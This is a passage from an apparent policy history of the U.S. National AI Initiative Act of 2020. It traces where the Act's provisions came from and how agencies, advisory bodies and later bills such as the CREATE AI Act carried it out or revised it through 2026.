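The history of the NAIRR task force is easier to trace. Eshoo introduced H.R. 7096 on June 4, 2020, with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat. Less than four weeks later, Horn's amendment contained nearly all of the bill's text. The bill, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020), refers in one place to the "National Sciences Foundation." Horn's amendment and the enacted law contain the same error, which the Code's editors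 point out in a footnote.

The task force was to have 12 members, four each from the Interagency Committee, universities and private organizations. It would study whether a shared computing system was feasible and propose a plan for one, covering who would own it, how researchers would get access, how to protect privacy and how to pay for it. It would dissolve 90 days after its final report. The section did not authorize the task force to build the system, which would require further action. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill on the subject, the CREATE AI Act.

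Horn's version doubled the time Eshoo had allowed, to 12 months for an interim report and another six for the final one. The conferees kept those deadlines but took away the task force's power to hire staff from outside the government. They also added the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and civil rights groups to those it had to consult. Horn's amendment had kept the Government Accountability Office's study of how much computing power researchers would need and required the task force to use its findings, but the conferees dropped the study.

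Eshoo had belonged to the AI Caucus since its launch, and BillTrack50 (2020) lists McNerney and Khanna, but not Olson, among the nine sponsors of her bill. Her bill is the clearest case of an AI Caucus member's language becoming part of the Act, but it doesn't show that the caucus adopted the proposal as a group. A Senate bill with the same name, S. 3890, appeared on the same day. According to Bill Sponsor, its sponsors were an Ohio Republican and a New Mexico Democrat, which fits Portman and Heinrich, the founders of the Senate AI Caucus.

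### The AI in Government Act

McNerney's other main proposal, the AI in Government Act, became part of a different law. The House passed it on September 14, 2020, according to Bill Sponsor's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Congress then included it in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a large spending law that Trump signed on December 27, 2020.

McNerney's law set up a center at the General Services Administration to help agencies adopt AI, and it told OMB to issue guidance on how they should use it. Agencies then had to publish plans for following the guidance. That requirement gave the White House more control over agencies than the National AI Initiative Act did, since the Initiative Office has no comparable power to make them respond.

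### Competing claims to credit

The Senate AI Caucus claims credit for sections 5101 to 5106, all of the Act's first title. The claim has a basis, since the bill its founders introduced in 2019 included a workforce study and versions of the office and both committees, and S. 3890 proposed the NAIRR task force. But much of the 2019 text had appeared in Lipinski's bill almost six weeks earlier, and at least some of the additions to section 5104 came from the FUTURE of AI Act. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) credits S. 1558 and H.R. 6216 as earlier versions but gives them a single title, though they were separate bills with different names and sponsors.

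Johnson and Lucas most likely supplied the law's wording. The House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020) describes Horn's amendment as based on their bill, H.R. 6216. The two texts support this, since they list the same four purposes for the Initiative and name the same 18 members of the Interagency Committee. The idea of coordinating research through an office and two committees is older than the bill. Lipinski proposed it eight months before Olson complained about duplication at the December 2019 panel, so Olson's remarks can't have been its source.

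The Computing Research Association described the Act as the result of more than two years of work to write its community's research roadmap and have it "translated into legislation." The association also endorsed the finished bill, according to House Science Committee Democrats, but that doesn't show that it helped write the legislation. The roadmap may well have influenced the Science Committee's staff, but the idea for the research institutes, for example, could also have come from the centers that Lipinski proposed in 2019.

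## How the law has been carried out, 2021 to 2026

Federal agencies produced most of the documents the Act required, but usually late. The bodies meant to run the Initiative have done worse. By the second half of 2026, the Advisory Committee had no meetings scheduled, and the White House was turning to a newer group for advice on AI strategy. The Act's funding authorizations had also expired, and Congress was considering bills to amend the Act.

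Four of the main products had fixed deadlines.

| Product | Due | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee's first report | January 1, 2022 | 2023 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | January 1, 2023 | January 26, 2023 |
| Strategic plan for AI research | January 1, 2023 | May 2023 |
| National Academies workforce study | January 1, 2023 | November 2024 |

The workforce study was almost two years late, but the delay probably made it more useful. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before the deadline, so a study finished on time would have included little about it. Unlike the Advisory Committee's reports, the study had to go to both chambers' labor committees, according to AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021).

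### The Initiative Office

OSTP launched the Initiative Office on January 12, 2021, eight days before President Trump's first term ended. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who already worked at OSTP, became its first director and served until August 2022, during the Biden administration. OSTP gave the Interagency Committee's job to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior officials formed in 2018. This was quick and avoided adding another committee to the overlapping ones Lipinski had complained about, but it also meant that the Act changed less about who coordinated federal research than one would expect from its text.

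The Act requires the Initiative Office to have "sufficient staff," some of them on loan from agencies, but sets no number. In its first report, the Advisory Committee called for clearer leadership, more staff and more funding for the government's AI work, according to MeriTalk. That advice covered more than the Initiative Office, but the office was responsible for providing a central point of contact for federal AI work.

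It is unclear whether anyone runs the office now. GAO, the congressional audit office, listed it among ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI as of July 2025. This shows that the office still existed in law, but not whether it had any staff. The House Science Committee's background paper for a January 2026 hearing on AI policy, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), described coordination of the Initiative as a task for OSTP and named no director of the Initiative Office.

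A smaller sign is a change in the title of the budget supplement from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. The fiscal 2023 title included the Initiative Office's name, but the title of the *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* does not. The office may survive mainly as a legal designation, with OSTP's ordinary staff doing whatever work remains.

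Meanwhile, the second Trump administration has built other structures. An April 2025 memo told OMB to set up a council of agencies' chief AI officers, which coordinates how the government develops and uses AI. Trump later announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to advise on AI strategy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. (In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," though an executive order cannot rename anything in a statute.)

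GovCIO Media names three other members of the force, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four comes from OSTP, Commerce, the NSF or the Energy Department, which chair the Interagency Committee under the Act. The force's remit is broader than research, so it could work alongside the committee. But Olson had wanted fewer offices doing similar things, and the government had more of them by 2026.

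### The Advisory Committee

The Commerce Department named the first members of the Advisory Committee, known as NAIAC, in April 2022. There were 27, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. They first met in May, four months after their first report was due. When NAIAC (2023) published that report, it had 26 members, with Miriam Vogel as chair and James Manyika as vice chair.

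The Advisory Committee's first report proposed 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House, according to NAIAC (2024). A second annual report followed, though the Act required one only every three years. The committee also launched its subcommittee on law enforcement, which looked at how police use of AI affects civil rights. In 2024 the committee published advice on AI safety, on scientific research and on protecting privacy when the government collects civil rights data. That September it published findings on how to field-test AI tools for law enforcement, according to NIST's *NAIAC* (2025). For most of 2023 and 2024, the committee was doing roughly what the Act had asked.

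On January 28, 2025, eight days into Trump's second term, the members voted for a draft list of ten priorities for the new administration. They wanted to open a dialogue with the administration's AI officials, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). FedScoop reported that Vogel told the meeting the panel wanted to commend the administration's public commitment to AI.

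The committee has been much less active since. In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings, and the names of current members were available only on request. NIST was still accepting nominations and had added that members might be asked for advice on the administration's AI plan.

The administration has terminated more than 100 science-focused advisory committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The Advisory Committee has some protection because the Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to have one and exempts it from the rule that ends such committees after a fixed period. But an administration can leave it idle, and the Act sets no minimum number of meetings. If the second annual report counts toward the three-year requirement, the next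 report isn't due until 2027.

### The strategic plan and the risk framework

The Select Committee's 2023 strategic plan kept the eight strategies from 2019 and added a ninth, on international cooperation. The Act requires an update at least every three years, so the next one was due in May 2026.

On April 29, 2025, NITRD's coordination office asked the public, on OSTP's behalf, how the Biden administration's research plan could be "rewritten" to secure American leadership, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The comment period closed a month later. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that OSTP lead publication of a new research plan. In January 2026 the House Science Committee still described the request for comments as the latest step.

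No replacement plan seems to have appeared since, so the Interagency Committee has probably missed its deadline. The joint budget proposal and the Advisory Committee's reviews both depend on the plan, and neither has a clear standard if an administration wants to discard the old plan but hasn't finished a new one.

NIST came closer to its deadline, publishing its AI Risk Management Framework less than four weeks late, after rounds of public drafts and workshops. In the framework, NIST asks organizations to assign internal responsibility for AI risks, identify the risks of a particular system in its setting, measure them, and decide how to deal with them.

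The Action Plan encourages NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but doesn't propose withdrawing the framework. Because the Act makes NIST responsible for updates, an administration can make such changes without going back to Congress. This flexibility has kept the framework in place under two very different administrations.

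### The research institutes and the money

By May 2023 the NSF and its partners had funded 25 AI research institutes. The NSF had announced the first seven in August 2020, before the Act passed, so the Act gave a legal basis to an existing program. A typical institute received about $20 million over five years. At that rate, 25 institutes cost about $100 million a year, or roughly a tenth of what the Act authorized for the NSF's AI work.

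It is hard to tell how much of the authorized money Congress provided. Appropriations laws mostly fund the NSF through broad accounts, such as research or education, and the agency decides how much of each goes to AI. Agencies estimate their own AI spending for the budget supplement, but the estimates depend on what each agency counts as AI, so they can't be compared directly with the $6.3 billion in the Act.

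The authorizations ended with fiscal 2025, on September 30, 2025. That removed the only spending levels Congress had set for the Initiative. It didn't close any program, because the NSF and the Energy Department can fund AI research under their general powers.

New money has gone to projects that the Act doesn't mention. After the Action Plan appeared, the NSF offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories that use AI. It also committed $75 million to open AI models for science, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the House Science Committee's background paper.

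The largest of these projects is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads with its 17 national laboratories. It will pool federal scientific data and advanced computing to speed up research, Scientific American reported. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for it, whereas the Act had authorized $1.15 billion over five years for the Energy Department's whole AI program. The announcement's headline doesn't distinguish new appropriations from money the department already had, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, the administration was willing to spend heavily on AI research and chose to do so outside the Initiative.

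### From the NAIRR task force to the CREATE AI Act

The NAIRR task force delivered its final report in January 2023. It concluded that a shared research system was feasible and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The next step was up to the White House and Congress.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the NSF to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which opened in January 2024. The pilot was to last two years and give researchers computing power, data, software and training, according to Axios (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the pilot continued. His administration's AI Action Plan recommended building on the pilot's partnerships with technology companies, and the NSF then announced a NAIRR Operations Center to expand the pilot.

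The AI Caucus has been more involved in NAIRR than in any other program under the Act. In July 2023, Eshoo and McCaul, then co-chairs of the caucus, introduced the first CREATE AI Act, which would have established NAIRR permanently at the NSF. Eshoo had also written the task force bill in 2020. The Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act on September 11, 2024, along with eight other AI bills, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Eshoo retired at the same time.

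Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reintroduced the bill on March 26, 2025. The Congressional AI Caucus lists him as one of its four chairs, with Don Beyer, Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui. The bill has 35 sponsors, 26 Democrats and nine Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*. They include Beyer and Matsui, both Democrats, but not McCaul, who co-led the 2023 version. Among the sponsors, Lieu had also cosponsored the FUTURE of AI Act in 2017, and Fitzpatrick had cosponsored Lipinski's GrAITR Act in 2019.

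Obernolte also chairs the Science Committee's research subcommittee, as Kratsios acknowledged in his opening remarks to the subcommittee (*Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). Only a committee can advance a bill, so the full committee's 29 to 0 vote on June 25, 2026, reflects Obernolte's position there more than it reflects the caucus as an organization.

The committee's new text, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would add NAIRR to the Act as a sixth title. It works as follows:

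- The director of the NSF would first have to decide that the pilot was successful. The bill gives no test for success.
- The NSF could then choose an organization outside government to run the system.
- Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofits could use it, as could federal agencies and small businesses with federal funding.
- The NSF could charge fees but would have to offer some free access.

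The bill doesn't authorize a specific sum. Agencies on the Interagency Committee could contribute computing power or money "as practicable and appropriate," and the size of the free tier would depend partly on appropriations. Congress had made the Initiative Office depend on similar voluntary contributions in 2020. A system the task force expected to cost more than $400 million a year would need much firmer support. The bill also doesn't change the Initiative's 2031 end date, so NAIRR could outlast the Interagency Committee that is supposed to help coordinate it.

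By early September 2026 the full House had not voted on the bill, according to LegiScan. A Senate version, introduced on April 29, had two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Bills to renew or amend the Act

The Science Committee said its January 2026 hearing would help it decide how to reauthorize the Act. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, was the only witness. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that he defended the administration's AI strategy and urged Congress to adopt a federal AI standard in place of differing state rules.

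At its June markup, the committee approved ten separate bills rather than a general reauthorization. The bills covered topics including AI education, the reporting of flaws in AI systems, and the energy use of data centers. Passing narrow bills may be easier than renewing the whole Act, but it leaves the Initiative's offices and committees unchanged.

One of the ten bills would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill 29 to 0 but put off decisions on the center's funding. According to the House Science Committee, Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the center's authorization to $100 million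 and another to let it hire enough technical experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also withdrew a funding amendment.

An amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, did pass. It would have CAISI assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. In 2020 the conferees had dropped forecasting of future AI capabilities from the NSF's list of research areas. Whitesides's amendment would bring part of that work back into government, as an assigned task rather than a listed research area.

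The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (2026), goes further and would write CAISI into the 2020 Act as section 5304. The center would have to monitor AI progress in the United States and among its competitors, including progress toward "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence." The draft would also order employment forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI, make developers of the most powerful models disclose more about safety, and address state laws on developing AI models. Much of this is regulation, which the 2020 Act avoided, and it will be harder to pass than a research program. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills from mid-2026, concerns sexual images published without consent.

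### A lasting structure or a weak one?

The House Science Committee makes the best case that the Act lasted. Its background paper for the January hearing notes that many of the agencies to which the Act gave AI duties also received major assignments in the Action Plan, and it calls the NAIRR pilot "successful." The NIST framework and the pilot also survived a change of party in the White House, and lawmakers who want new AI programs now write them as amendments to the Act. An executive order would have been much easier to undo, as the revocation of Biden's order shows.

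The Advisory Committee's 2023 report supports the opposing view, that federal AI work lacked leadership, staff and money. House Democrats raised a similar concern in January 2026, when they asked Kratsios how staff losses and the administration's proposed budgets would affect the Action Plan, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). Their questions were about a different plan, but the same agencies carry out much of both. Scientific American's account of the administration's priorities also supports this view, since the two initiatives Kratsios highlighted were the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission.

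These views are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the Act. Most of the successes are products and programs at NIST and the NSF, which had their own staff and budgets, while most of the weaknesses are in the central bodies, which had neither. The pilot is a partial exception because it needed an executive order to start, although the NSF ran it.

An independent audit could test how much of this was due to the Act. GAO's 2025 inventory listed 94 government-wide AI requirements but didn't assess compliance with the Act. An earlier GAO audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully met AI requirements in executive orders, White House guidance and one law. That law was probably caucus co-chair McNerney's lesser-known AI in Government Act, because GAO's recommendations included a federal job category for AI workers, which his law required. The National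 AI Initiative Act had no comparable review.
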